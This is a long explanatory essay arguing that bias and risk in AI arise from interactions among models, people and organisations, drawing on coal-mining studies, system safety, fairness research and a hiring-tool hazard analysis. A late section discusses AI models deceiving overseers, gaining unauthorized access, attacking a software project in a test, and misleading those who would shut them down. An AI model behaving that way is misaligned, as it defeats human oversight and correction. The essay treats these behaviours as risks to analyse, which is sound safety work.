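# AI systems as socio-technical systems: how bias and risk arise in use, and what human oversight and diverse review teams can find

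## What it means to call an AI system socio-technical

A socio-technical system is a combination of technology, people, organisation and social setting whose behaviour depends on how those parts interact. A hospital ward with its monitors and nurses is an example. Researchers and standards bodies who call AI systems socio-technical are claiming that when such a system treats people unfairly or puts them in danger, the cause often lies in how the software, its operators, the organisation that bought it and the surrounding society interact. People who accept that claim usually recommend tests under real working conditions, human supervision of automated decisions, and diverse review teams.

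The idea is older than AI. It comes from British coal mines in the years after the Second World War.

### The coal mines

Before mechanisation, British miners worked in small groups that handled the whole job of getting coal. Eight to Late's *From the coalface*, a 2015 essay, describes groups of six who covered three shifts in pairs. Each man could do almost any task at the seam, so each pair could pick up where the last had stopped. The group bargained with management over the price of its coal and split the money equally.

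Electrical cutters and conveyor belts let miners work one very long coal face instead of many short ones, a method called longwall mining. Managers divided the new work much as in a factory. One shift undercut the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto the conveyor and propped up the roof, and another moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man had one task, and supervisors took over coordination.

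In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that productivity in the newly nationalised coal industry failed to keep pace with mechanisation, that men were leaving for the factories, and that absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, wrote the field's founding paper, "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting", in 1951 with Ken Bamforth, a former miner who held a fellowship there. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, the paper argues that the longwall method scattered men over long distances and separate shifts, so no team could see the whole task, and that poor morale, blaming and resistance followed despite the gain in efficiency.

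*Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from the 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. On the conventional face, 38 men belonged to 14 groups, each with its own pay sheet. Cutters earned by the yard, so they did not much care if they left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton, and they gave little thought to whether their roof props would get in the way of the men who moved the conveyor. The crew spent 32 per cent of its time at the face on work outside the main production cycle. Only 7 percentage points of that was unavoidable, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. Nobody objected to doing this extra work, because management paid for it.

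So a group could do well by its own measure while the coal face as a whole fell behind. At the end of the filling shift, 69 per cent of the production cycles were running late. The managers had stopped noticing the delays. They recommended the seam to the researchers as "very normal and well established", and at first did not believe that the crew's organisation could be the problem.

The other face used the same cutting technology with what the researchers called composite working. Its 41 men worked as a single team, split their pay equally, and chose how to rotate among tasks and shifts. They produced 5.3 tons per man-shift, compared with 3.5 on the conventional face, but the raw gap overstates their advantage because they had thicker coal and better haulage. After adjusting for these differences, Trist and colleagues put the conventional face at 78 per cent of its estimated potential and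 the composite face at 95 per cent. Absence was 20.0 per cent of possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the composite one. Supervisors had to settle 170 separate items on the conventional face's price list and seven on the composite face's.

The comparison covers only one pair of faces, and the researchers said it could establish "the direction, if not the magnitude" of the effect. The composite team had also chosen its own members, and its pay scheme differed as well as its division of labour, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of teamwork from the effects of selection and incentives. It does show fairly well that two crews can get very different results from much the same equipment.

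Trist concluded from such cases that employers should use joint design, planning the work group and the machine together to find what he called the "best match" between them. Engineers had usually chosen the machinery first and then set up whatever organisation it seemed to require. If the workers suffered, the employer might offer better conditions or friendlier management. Under joint design, the best choice of machine depends on how the work is organised, and vice versa. A conveyor that suits a self-managing team, for example, may be a poor choice for 14 groups with separate pay sheets. Miners at Haighmoor, a South Yorkshire seam, had already shown that such a match was possible by reviving the old self-managing groups at a higher level of mechanisation, with high output and few accidents. The regional coal board nevertheless stopped the research there because it feared the shift in power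 that more independent groups would bring.

Trist wanted studies at three levels: the immediate work group, the whole organisation, and the wider society with its industries and institutions. Writers on AI have kept that range but are interested in different outcomes. The Tavistock researchers measured tonnage, absence and job satisfaction, which can't show whether a computer program discriminates. Their coal studies offer a way to look for causes, but evidence about AI has to come from studying AI systems.

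### Model, AI system and deployment context

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, adopted the term "socio-technical" in its voluntary guidance on AI bias. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote that AI is "neither built nor deployed in a vacuum". FedScoop reported that this was the first NIST document to consistently treat AI systems as socio-technical. It preceded the agency's broader framework for managing AI risk.

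Schwartz and colleagues use "model" and "algorithm" interchangeably, and use "system" for anything from the software alone to the software and the organisation around it. Stricter definitions help us decide where a harm comes from when, for example, a tool ranks job applicants.

The *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any use. Here it takes the text of an application and returns a score. If its developers trained it on past hiring decisions, the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the employer cares about. It measures how closely an applicant resembles people the firm once hired, while the employer wants to know who would do the job well.

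The *AI system* is the model together with its data feeds, interface, thresholds, operators and procedures, as an employer actually runs it. It includes the program that extracts text from a CV, the cut-off score, the screen that shows the ranked candidates, the recruiter who reads the ranking, and any rule about when she may depart from it.

The *deployment context* is where an organisation uses the system, who operates it, which people it is used on and what it is used for. A supermarket filling 300 seasonal jobs and a law firm filling two permanent ones could buy the same ranking tool but would use it in different contexts.

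Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a model scores the women slightly lower on average. With a low cut-off, 120 men and 100 women are invited to interview, so the selection rates are 60 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.83. With a high cut-off, 20 men and 13 women are invited, and the ratio drops to 0.65. US federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The choice of cut-off therefore determines whether the employer meets this threshold, even though the model and the applicants are the same. A recruiter can also set the cut-off without meaning to, by reading down the list and stopping once she has enough names.

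In this example, the disparity starts with the model's lower scores for women, which a test of the model alone would have found. That test could not have determined how large the disparity would be among the people who get interviews, because that depends on a number the employer chooses.

Schwartz and colleagues describe "screen out", a problem in disability law in which a person loses a job opportunity because a disability makes them do badly on an assessment. Developers can check whether disabled and non-disabled applicants score equally well on average, but an assessment that passes this check can still screen out an individual applicant. The remedy may be a reasonable accommodation, such as a different way of taking the assessment. This is a change to the employer's procedure, and adjusting the model's average scores would not guarantee it.

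### Three sources of bias

Bias here means a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups. In statistics, the word covers any systematic distortion, and *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) points out that some bias in an AI system is harmless or even necessary. Schwartz and colleagues sort the sources of AI bias into three categories: statistical, human and systemic.

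Statistical bias arises when the data do not represent the population, or when the modelling distorts it. The error is consistently in one direction, so it does not average out, and it can occur without anyone being prejudiced. If most of the CVs used to train the ranking model came from people with unbroken careers, its scores may be less accurate for people who took years out to raise children.

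Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use when they judge with incomplete information. In its announcement of the guidance, NIST gave the example of authorities who let a person's neighbourhood influence whether they consider that person a suspect. A recruiter who sees a two-year gap in a CV and assumes the worst is taking a similar shortcut. Developers also use shortcuts, which affect which data they collect and whether they think a job calls for AI.

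Systemic bias lies in the procedures of institutions, and it can persist even when everyone follows the rules. A firm that finds most of its staff through referrals from current employees will tend to hire people who resemble them, even if nobody on the hiring panel is prejudiced.

The categories of bias overlap. For example, a referral policy shapes who gets hired, and the hiring records become training data. The systemic disparity then appears in the model's scores, where a data scientist would probably call it statistical. This is part of the argument for looking beyond the model, since correcting the scores would leave in place the referral policy that shapes next year's data. Because the categories overlap, nobody can simply count how much bias belongs to each source. NIST illustrated its announcement with an iceberg, with technical bias above the waterline and human and systemic bias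 below. The image suggests that technical bias is the smaller part, but a list of categories can't establish proportions. Schwartz and colleagues built their list from a literature review, a workshop, expert discussions and public comments, which are reasonable ways to identify where to look for bias.

### Oversight and review teams

Human oversight means that a person, called the overseer, monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. The overseer overrides the system by rejecting or changing its output. In the hiring example, the recruiter is the overseer, and she overrides the tool when she interviews someone it ranked 90th.

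A recruiter who reviews a model's ranking of candidates may not correct its errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It differs from bias between groups, but it can let that bias through. If the model ranks women too low and the recruiter accepts the ranking unchecked, the model's bias becomes part of the firm's decision. She can also override a sound ranking in favour of candidates who remind her of herself.

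In the NIST guidance, Schwartz and colleagues count a human in the loop among the practices that matter for reducing bias, but they warn that teams often have inaccurate expectations of what human oversight can accomplish. They add that people's biases are mostly unconscious, and that being aware of them does not bring them under control. If people are one of the three sources of bias, then adding a person to the system adds a possible source of error as well as a possible check.

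A diverse review team is a group of reviewers who differ in demographic background, discipline or experience. Advocates often conflate these, but a team can have one kind of diversity without another. Five software engineers of different sexes and ethnicities are demographically diverse but share a discipline, while an engineer, an employment lawyer and a psychologist who grew up in the same suburb have different disciplines but similar demographic backgrounds. Diversity of experience means differences in what people have lived through or worked at. For example, a reviewer who has applied for jobs with a screen reader may try things that neither of those teams would think of.

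Reva Schwartz, the guidance's lead author, called for experts from fields beyond engineering and for listening to affected communities. She was asking for variety of discipline and experience, and did not mention the team's demographic make-up in that statement. The coal research offers a small example of how experience can help. According to Trist, the Tavistock Institute learned of the Haighmoor seam because Bamforth visited the colliery where he used to work and brought back the news. This is one anecdote, and it concerns access as much as insight, since the local managers and union let Trist in after Bamforth introduced him.

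### Four claims

The case for governing AI systems as socio-technical comes down to four claims:

1. **Harms arise from interaction.** Many of the harms of AI come from a model in combination with its operators, the organisation that deploys it and the society it acts on. The claim would be in trouble if most harms turned out to be faults of the model that appear wherever anyone uses it.
2. **Model-level testing misses them.** Measuring a model's outputs on set inputs, with no real users or workplace involved, leaves these harms undetected. Field testing, which measures what happens when real people use the system under realistic conditions, should then give different answers. If scores on the bench reliably predicted results in use, the claim would be wrong.
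3. **Human overseers can catch them.** For this to hold, overseers have to reject bad outputs more readily than good ones, and do so under the workload of an ordinary job.
4. **Diverse review teams find more of them.** The fair comparison is with a less diverse team of the same size, with the same time and skill. Reviewers may inspect documents, or they may do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its faults.

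Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another. They could agree that harms arise from interaction but doubt that a tired recruiter will notice them, or think that oversight works well but that the composition of the review team makes no difference.

They also call for different evidence. An experimenter can plant a known error in a ranking and count how many overseers catch it. A working personnel department has no list of correct answers to check overseers against, but it does have deadlines and consequences that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

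| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and hazard analysis | How harm could arise even when each part works as its designers intended | How often that happens |
| Inquiries into failures | The chain of decisions behind a real harm | How common such chains are, since uneventful deployments rarely get an inquiry |
| Measurements of systems in use | The size of errors and group differences among real people | Which part caused them, when software, staff and policy changed together |
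| Controlled experiments | Whether changing one thing, such as the advice an overseer sees or the make-up of a team, changes the result | Whether the effect survives routine, workload and real stakes |
| Field studies of oversight | How often overseers override a system at work, and in whose favour | Whether an override was correct, when nobody knows the right answer |
| Laws and organisations' records | What the rules require and what organisations report doing | Whether any of it reduces harm |

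## The theoretical argument that safety and fairness belong to the whole system

The theory that safety belongs to a whole system comes mostly from the American missile programmes of the 1950s, rather than from the coal researchers, who studied output and morale. According to NASA's *introduction to system safety* (2013), nobody was specifically responsible for safety while the Atlas and Titan missiles were being developed. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component or subsystem, which left no one responsible for the places where components met. Aircraft makers and the nuclear power industry could change their designs slowly and learn from experience, but missile builders were combining complex, unproven technologies with few chances to test them. In response, they developed system safety, a discipline that starts from the harm a whole system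 could do and works back to its parts.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes two kinds of accident in her lecture notes *Software System Safety* (2004). In the first kind, one or more components fail. The second kind, system accidents, arise in the interactions among components and may happen without any component failing.

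The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is a standard example. Nobody knows for certain what destroyed it, but Thomas (2015) sets out the likely sequence in teaching slides. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their touchdown sensors sent a momentary signal. The software then shut down the descent engines, as it was required to, and the lander fell freely and hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour. If an engineer had tested the sensors, the software and the engines separately, all of them would have passed.

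Leveson told the trade magazine Control that safety is "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines a property as emergent if people can describe it briefly in terms of the whole system, but describing it in terms of the separate parts would be needlessly complex or difficult. For example, "the engines cut out before landing" is a short description of what the lander did, but nobody could have listed it as a fault in the sensor's data sheet.

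This is why Leveson insists on separating safety from reliability. A reliable component consistently does what its specification requires. Engineers traditionally made systems safer by adding spare components in case one broke, but a second touchdown sensor of the same design would probably have sent the same false signal. She wants engineers to treat safety as a control problem, which means keeping the system out of hazardous states whether or not anything has broken. Leveson and Stephanopoulos also object to explaining an accident as a chain of events, which they think oversimplifies its causes. In their example, the chain ends in a ruptured tank, and an engineer can list a standard fix for each event.

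The sociologist Charles Perrow had already proposed two conditions under which such accidents become "normal". One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways their designers did not foresee. The other is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, by Leveson and her co-authors, is less fatalistic. It argues that designers choose complex, tightly coupled designs for their extra functions and efficiency, and that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Engineers also do not have to foresee every accident to protect people. A shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without knowing all the ways a ship might sink.

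Kroll and colleagues apply this theory to AI. They treat a model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring), including those for "fairness", "safety" and "alignment", as properties of a component. In their view, good scores are necessary but cannot establish that a deployed system is safe. They also argue that a large general-purpose model only looks like a single part, and that it contains a vast number of components, inputs and human choices. This answers the possible objection that such a model does so much by itself that few interactions remain to worry about.

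Boeing's 737 MAX shows how evidence about a component can mislead. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed successfully in a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Chernobyl, their other main case, supports the argument less clearly. They write that investigators found no specific component failure, but the reactor's control rods had a dangerous design, and whether a badly designed rod counts as a "failed component" depends partly on how the term is defined.

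*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, takes the theory furthest. It argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Reliability is not sufficient because an accurate facial recognition system can help malicious users marginalise a group more reliably. It is not necessary either. Aviation uses imperfect weather models but stays safe because real-time measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 review by 96 experts, for defining safety as avoiding harmful outputs and a system as models, interfaces and filters, without the user. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because safety requirements come from a context of use.

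The weather example supports a weaker conclusion than Dobbe draws from it, because it works only where the rest of the system can absorb errors. Suppose pilots catch nine in ten bad forecasts. If meteorologists halve the number of bad forecasts and pilots stay as vigilant, half as many will get past the pilots. A component's reliability can therefore greatly affect safety, even though reliability and safety are different.

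### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make a parallel argument about fairness in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Programmers learn to treat a piece of software as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it, which they call abstraction. Researchers on fair machine learning did the same when they defined fairness as a mathematical condition that a model's outputs had to meet. Selbst and colleagues argue that this is a category error, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and a tool inside one of those systems cannot be fair on its own. They describe five traps that follow from ignoring the surroundings. Their main example is a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, which a judge reads before deciding on release or detention.

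A developer falls into the *framing trap* by failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. With risk scores, the developer leaves out the judge. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups, and judges never detain anyone it recommends for release. If judges follow every detention recommendation for the first group but override a third of them for the second, the court detains 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. The court then treats the groups unequally even though the tool's recommendations were equal. Selbst and colleagues cite research showing that real judges do not follow such recommendations consistently.

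Models that are fair individually can also produce an unfair result when combined, even if no human intervenes. The course text *Science and Technology Studies* gives this as the rule "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply for a job at a firm that uses two screening tools and interviews only people who pass both. Each tool passes 50 men and 50 women when tested on the whole pool. If the tools pass the same 50 men but have only 25 women in common, the firm interviews twice as many men as women.

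People fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool to a setting its designers did not have in mind. Programmers prize code that works anywhere, so a developer might take a method for predicting good hires and offer it to courts. But an employer whose CV screen wrongly lets someone through wastes an interview, while a person whom a court's risk score wrongly marks as dangerous may stay in jail. The balance between errors that suited the employer can therefore be quite wrong for the court. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool.

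In the *formalism trap*, a developer treats a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. For example, computer scientists have turned the US four-fifths guideline on selection rates into a mathematical definition of discrimination. In law, the guideline is only the first step. The employer can reply that its selection test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the person suing can answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. Two employers with the same ratio of selection rates can therefore get opposite verdicts.

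People also change their behaviour in response to a new tool, which Selbst and colleagues call the *ripple effect trap*. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, drew partly on a questionnaire covering, for example, how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses that his answer will count against him has a reason to lie. If the developers assumed honest answers, such lies make the scores less accurate. Selbst and colleagues offer this as a plausible reaction and do not report observing it.

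The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must be technology. If a county wants fewer people in jail before trial, it could release defendants charged with non-violent crimes, and then it might not need a risk score for them. A team that begins with a model never makes that comparison. Selbst and colleagues therefore tell designers to go through the traps in reverse order, asking first whether they should build anything.

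Considering the whole system could overwhelm a designer, since any court is connected to police, housing, elections and much else. The paper advises only that designers draw the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as the score and the judge, and tell people where the boundary is. That keeps the problem manageable and makes the argument easier to test.

### Missing context and misuse

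The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering deliberate misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

They use phishing as an example. A phishing email may remind someone of an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The email's text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link or the attachment, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse every such request, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, including honest marketing. Similarly, someone can create disinformation by asking a model for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards.

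Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are a separate problem that developers might one day fix, since the phishing writer does not need one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where the attack arrives, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They also think a company hosting a model can detect misuse more easily by looking back over an account's hundreds of requests than the model can from each request as it comes.

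Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is wrong whatever anyone does with it. Developers should therefore train models to refuse to produce it. They put reproducing memorised copyrighted text in the same class. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile, because users lose much less when a model refuses all nudes than when it refuses all emails.

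The essay is mainly about misuse. It says the argument also applies to bias and accidents, though less strongly, and that red teaming and alignment work remain useful. Selbst and colleagues offer better support for the claim that fairness isn't a model property.

One answer to the phishing example is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes using verified facts about the user, such as an institutional affiliation or an identity confirmed by the kind of checks banks run on customers. A verified laboratory and an anonymous account could then get different answers to the same request about a dangerous pathogen. This weakens the claim that nobody can tell good requests from bad ones, but it does not make safety a property of the model, because the check happens outside it.

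The gap also depends on how much of a job the model does. An AI agent that both writes the email and builds the fake login page has the malicious part in its context. An attacker can still split the work between accounts, so the extra context helps most against careless attackers.

### The same model in two populations

Simple arithmetic explains part of what people mean by "context matters". Suppose a welfare office uses a model that flags 90 of every 100 fraudulent claims (a sensitivity of 90 per cent) and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 honest ones (a false-positive rate of 5 per cent). The office first runs the model on 10,000 people whose claims caseworkers had already found suspicious, 20 per cent of whom are committing fraud. It then runs the same model on 10,000 ordinary claimants, 1 per cent of whom are committing fraud.

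| | 20 per cent fraud | 1 per cent fraud |
|---|---|---|
| People committing fraud | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 90 |
| Honest claimants | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False flags | 400 | 495 |
| All flags | 2,200 | 585 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82 per cent | 15 per cent |

The model is the same for both groups. From the first group to the second, the number of honest people it flags rises from 400 to 495, but the number of real cases it flags falls from 1,800 to 90. An investigator who learned to trust the flags in the first group would accuse more than five honest people for every fraudster in the second.

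If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the prevalence (the share of people who really are cases), the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With this model, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right when prevalence is below about 5.3 per cent.

This calculation shows that the meaning of a flag depends on where an office uses the model, but it doesn't show emergence in Leveson's sense, because anyone who knows the two test results and the prevalence can work out the answer in advance. The model-level test supplied the two results but not the prevalence. It also couldn't establish that the 90 and 5 per cent would hold among ordinary claimants, whose frauds may look different from the ones caseworkers notice.

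### Where safety work should happen

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or the deployment context. He argued that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept exceptions, and O'Keefe accepts that many measures belong elsewhere. But they use "model property" in different senses. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can tell if a model is safe without knowing its context, while O'Keefe asks where an intervention does some good. Changing a component can help even when safety depends on context. The safety of a car journey depends on the road, the driver and the speed limit,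 and manufacturers still fit seatbelts. A system-level diagnosis can also lead to a demand for a better component, as it did in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book from which Kroll and colleagues took their title. In it, Ralph Nader attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, offer a more useful way to divide the work. They use "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in its context of use. They use "upstream" for what developers of general-purpose models do, which is mostly to test and limit capabilities, such as help with weapons, before anyone knows the application.

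A humanoid robot illustrates downstream work. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers limit how much force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers would not arrive at either measure from an upstream assessment of the robot's general abilities.

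Some engineering standards let a manufacturer analyse a component separately from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues say from experience that this is difficult even for an electric car's motor. One car might have a motor for each wheel and another might have a single motor on the rear axle, and an analyst has to work through every arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, which gives Dobbe's pessimism some support.

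Still, McDermid and colleagues think upstream and downstream work could inform each other. Upstream researchers have identified general ways in which models go wrong, such as distributional shift, where the data in use differ from the data in training. A downstream engineer can turn that into specific questions, such as whether a driving system trained in France would misread German signs, or whether one trained in the United States would choose an unsafe path in Britain. Upstream tests could then serve as evidence for a later safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. McDermid and colleagues call this linkage a research problem, so it remains a proposal.

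### Can the theory be wrong?

After an accident, someone can nearly always find an interaction to blame. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) sums up Leveson's position as the view that accidents always result from design error. If a part breaks, the designers should have allowed for it, and if an operator slips, they should have made the slip harmless. This may be good advice to designers, but as a theory it is hard to refute because any accident fits it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) make a related complaint in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, where they fault Perrow's theory and its main rival for leaving key concepts ambiguous.

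Researchers can test the theory by predicting, before they look at the data, how much a specific part of the system outside the model will change a specific outcome. For example, when judges use a risk score to decide whom to detain, the framing trap implies that detention rates will differ between groups by more than the tool's recommendations do. If judges in a county depart from the recommendations equally often for both groups and in the same direction, the tool's fairness guarantee roughly holds there and the prediction was wrong.

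Recent papers examine this argument in groups of AI agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) theorizes that well-aligned models can together produce outcomes that no single model was trained for. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can itself cause coordination problems and make the group's results worse. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) makes the much bolder claim that how models pass information to one another determines safety and fairness more than the models' alignment or size does.

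*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models score differently on safety benchmarks when they run inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that wraps around a model, for example by giving it tools or splitting a job among several copies. Gringras registered his hypotheses in advance and counted any change of less than two percentage points as practically equivalent to none, so the test could have found no meaningful effect. Six leading models answered questions from four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They answered either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers.

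Two of the scaffolds had little effect on average. One let a model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, the other used multiple agents, and each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third, called map-reduce, split a question into pieces for separate copies of the model and then combined their answers, which lowered the share by 7.3 points. Much of that drop seems to have occurred because the splitting step usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1 per cent. This gap is less striking than it looks because the benchmarks measure different things and some are much harder than others.

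These averages are evidence against the bold claim about interaction patterns. The choice of model mattered more than two of the three scaffolds did. Without a scaffold, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 85.2 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 4 67.0 per cent, a gap of 18 points. But the averages also hid large differences in how scaffolds affected each model. With map-reduce, Opus fell by 15.5 points and Llama rose by 0.9, which nearly closed the gap. On the sycophancy questions alone, Opus got 16.8 points worse and Llama 18.8 points better. A buyer who chose Opus for its score without a scaffold and then ran it inside map-reduce would have lost almost all of its advantage.

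Scaffolds can therefore change how safe a model is, but they do not always make it less safe. Gringras concludes that developers should test each configuration. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), however, reports that models operating a computer did consistently worse on safety inside multi-agent frameworks than alone. Neither study included a human user or a workplace, so they test how models interact with other software but not the social half of the theory.

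### Models whose own dispositions cause harm

System safety developed around valves, sensors and fixed programs. But a highly autonomous model might cause harm through a disposition of its own, a tendency that appears in many settings, such as deceiving its overseers or gaining unauthorized access. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, arguing that this framing draws attention away from how risk arises among components in real systems.

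Their own definition of emergence makes it hard to argue that safety and fairness always belong to the whole system. They call a property emergent when it has a simple description at the level of the system and a complicated one at the level of the parts. If a model deceived its overseers in a bank, a hospital and a software firm, with different tools and different staff, the simplest description would be that this model deceives people. A description based on the organisational weaknesses of all three institutions would be more complicated. By that standard, the harm belongs largely to the model.

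McDermid and colleagues partly share this view. They describe autonomy as a potential common cause, an engineering term for one underlying problem that makes several things fail together, as when flooding knocks out both a pump and its backup. They also say that an autonomous model could be harmless or even beneficial, and that nobody can assess the risk without knowing the application. Yet common causes are dangerous partly because they defeat the usual protection of having one component check another. McDermid and colleagues point out that if developers use one AI to check another, and both learned from the same data, they may fail in the same way. An engineer who looks at a single deployment could easily miss this shared weakness.

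A model's surroundings still limit what its tendencies can lead to. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish misaligned autonomous systems from human misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure to deploy, and they note that a system's effects depend on its abilities, its permissions, its users and the safeguards around it. For instance, when a model attacked a real software project during a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had left internet access on and switched cyber safeguards off. A model with the same tendencies but no outside connection could not have attacked the project.

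Leveson's lifeboat example also applies to AI models, because an organisation can restrict a model's permissions and prepare to shut it down without predicting what might go wrong inside it. The comparison fails if the model can interfere with those measures, for example by misleading the person who would order the shutdown. Engineers then need evidence about how the model tends to behave before they can say how much protection the rest of the system gives.

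Running one model in many different deployments could provide such evidence. If a harmful behaviour appears across the deployments, the developer is best placed to remove it, and warnings from model-level tests should also apply to new uses. If the behaviour appears only with certain tools, permissions or instructions, the organisation that deploys the model can prevent it by changing them.

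## Hazard analysis of a whole system, worked through on a hiring tool

Hazard analysis means listing the ways a system could cause harm before it has caused any. If harm comes from interactions, as system-safety engineers argue, the list has to cover operators and managers as well as software. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for making such a list, grew out of Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the standard instructions.

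Analysts work in four steps. They name the losses and hazards, diagram who controls whom, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and write scenarios that explain how those actions could happen. As they go, they turn their findings into constraints, which are conditions the system must meet.

An imaginary insurance company wants to fill ten customer-service jobs and receives 1,000 applications. It has bought a ranking tool from a vendor. One program extracts the text of each CV, and a model trained on the company's past hires scores the text. A recruiter then sees the applicants in order of score, 25 to a page.

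### Losses and hazards

A loss is damage to something that a stakeholder values. Leveson and Thomas count deaths and injuries, but also leaked information, a damaged reputation and anything else a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so the method can cover unfairness as well as accidents. The insurance company might list four losses:

- Someone who could do the job loses a fair chance of getting it.
- The company misses good staff.
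- Someone leaks or misuses applicants' personal information.
- The company or the vendor gets sued or loses its reputation.

If only the company's managers write this list, they may leave out the first loss, because wrongly rejecting an applicant does them no harm that they can see. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*. They concede that the method cannot make analysts be thorough, but a written list at least lets other people see what is missing and object.

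A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, for example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind, which the engineers cannot control.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe a hazard as a state of the whole system and leave the causes for later. By this rule, "the recruiter reads only the first page" is a cause. The hazard is that the company rejects qualified people whose applications nobody has read. This could also happen if the software automatically rejected everyone below a certain score, a cause that an analyst who started with the recruiter might miss.

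The handbook recommends no more than seven to ten hazards. Here are eight for the insurance company. For the middle column, we assume that testers run the model on clean CV texts and examine its scores.

| Hazard | Would a model-level test show it? | Who would probably notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Women get lower scores than equally qualified men | Yes, if the testers know each applicant's sex and have a sound measure of qualification | A data scientist working with someone who has done the job |
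| The company judges people on garbled versions of their CVs | No | The engineer who runs the upload page, or an applicant whose CV has an unusual layout |
| The company rejects qualified people whose applications nobody has read | No | The recruiter |
| A disabled applicant cannot get a different form of assessment | No | A disabled applicant or an employment lawyer |
| The company ranks people for a job that has since changed | Partly: the testers would need CVs and performance records from the new job | The manager of the team that is hiring |
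| The company compares scores from two versions of the model | Partly: a test can show that the versions differ, but not that the company mixed them | The vendor's release engineer |
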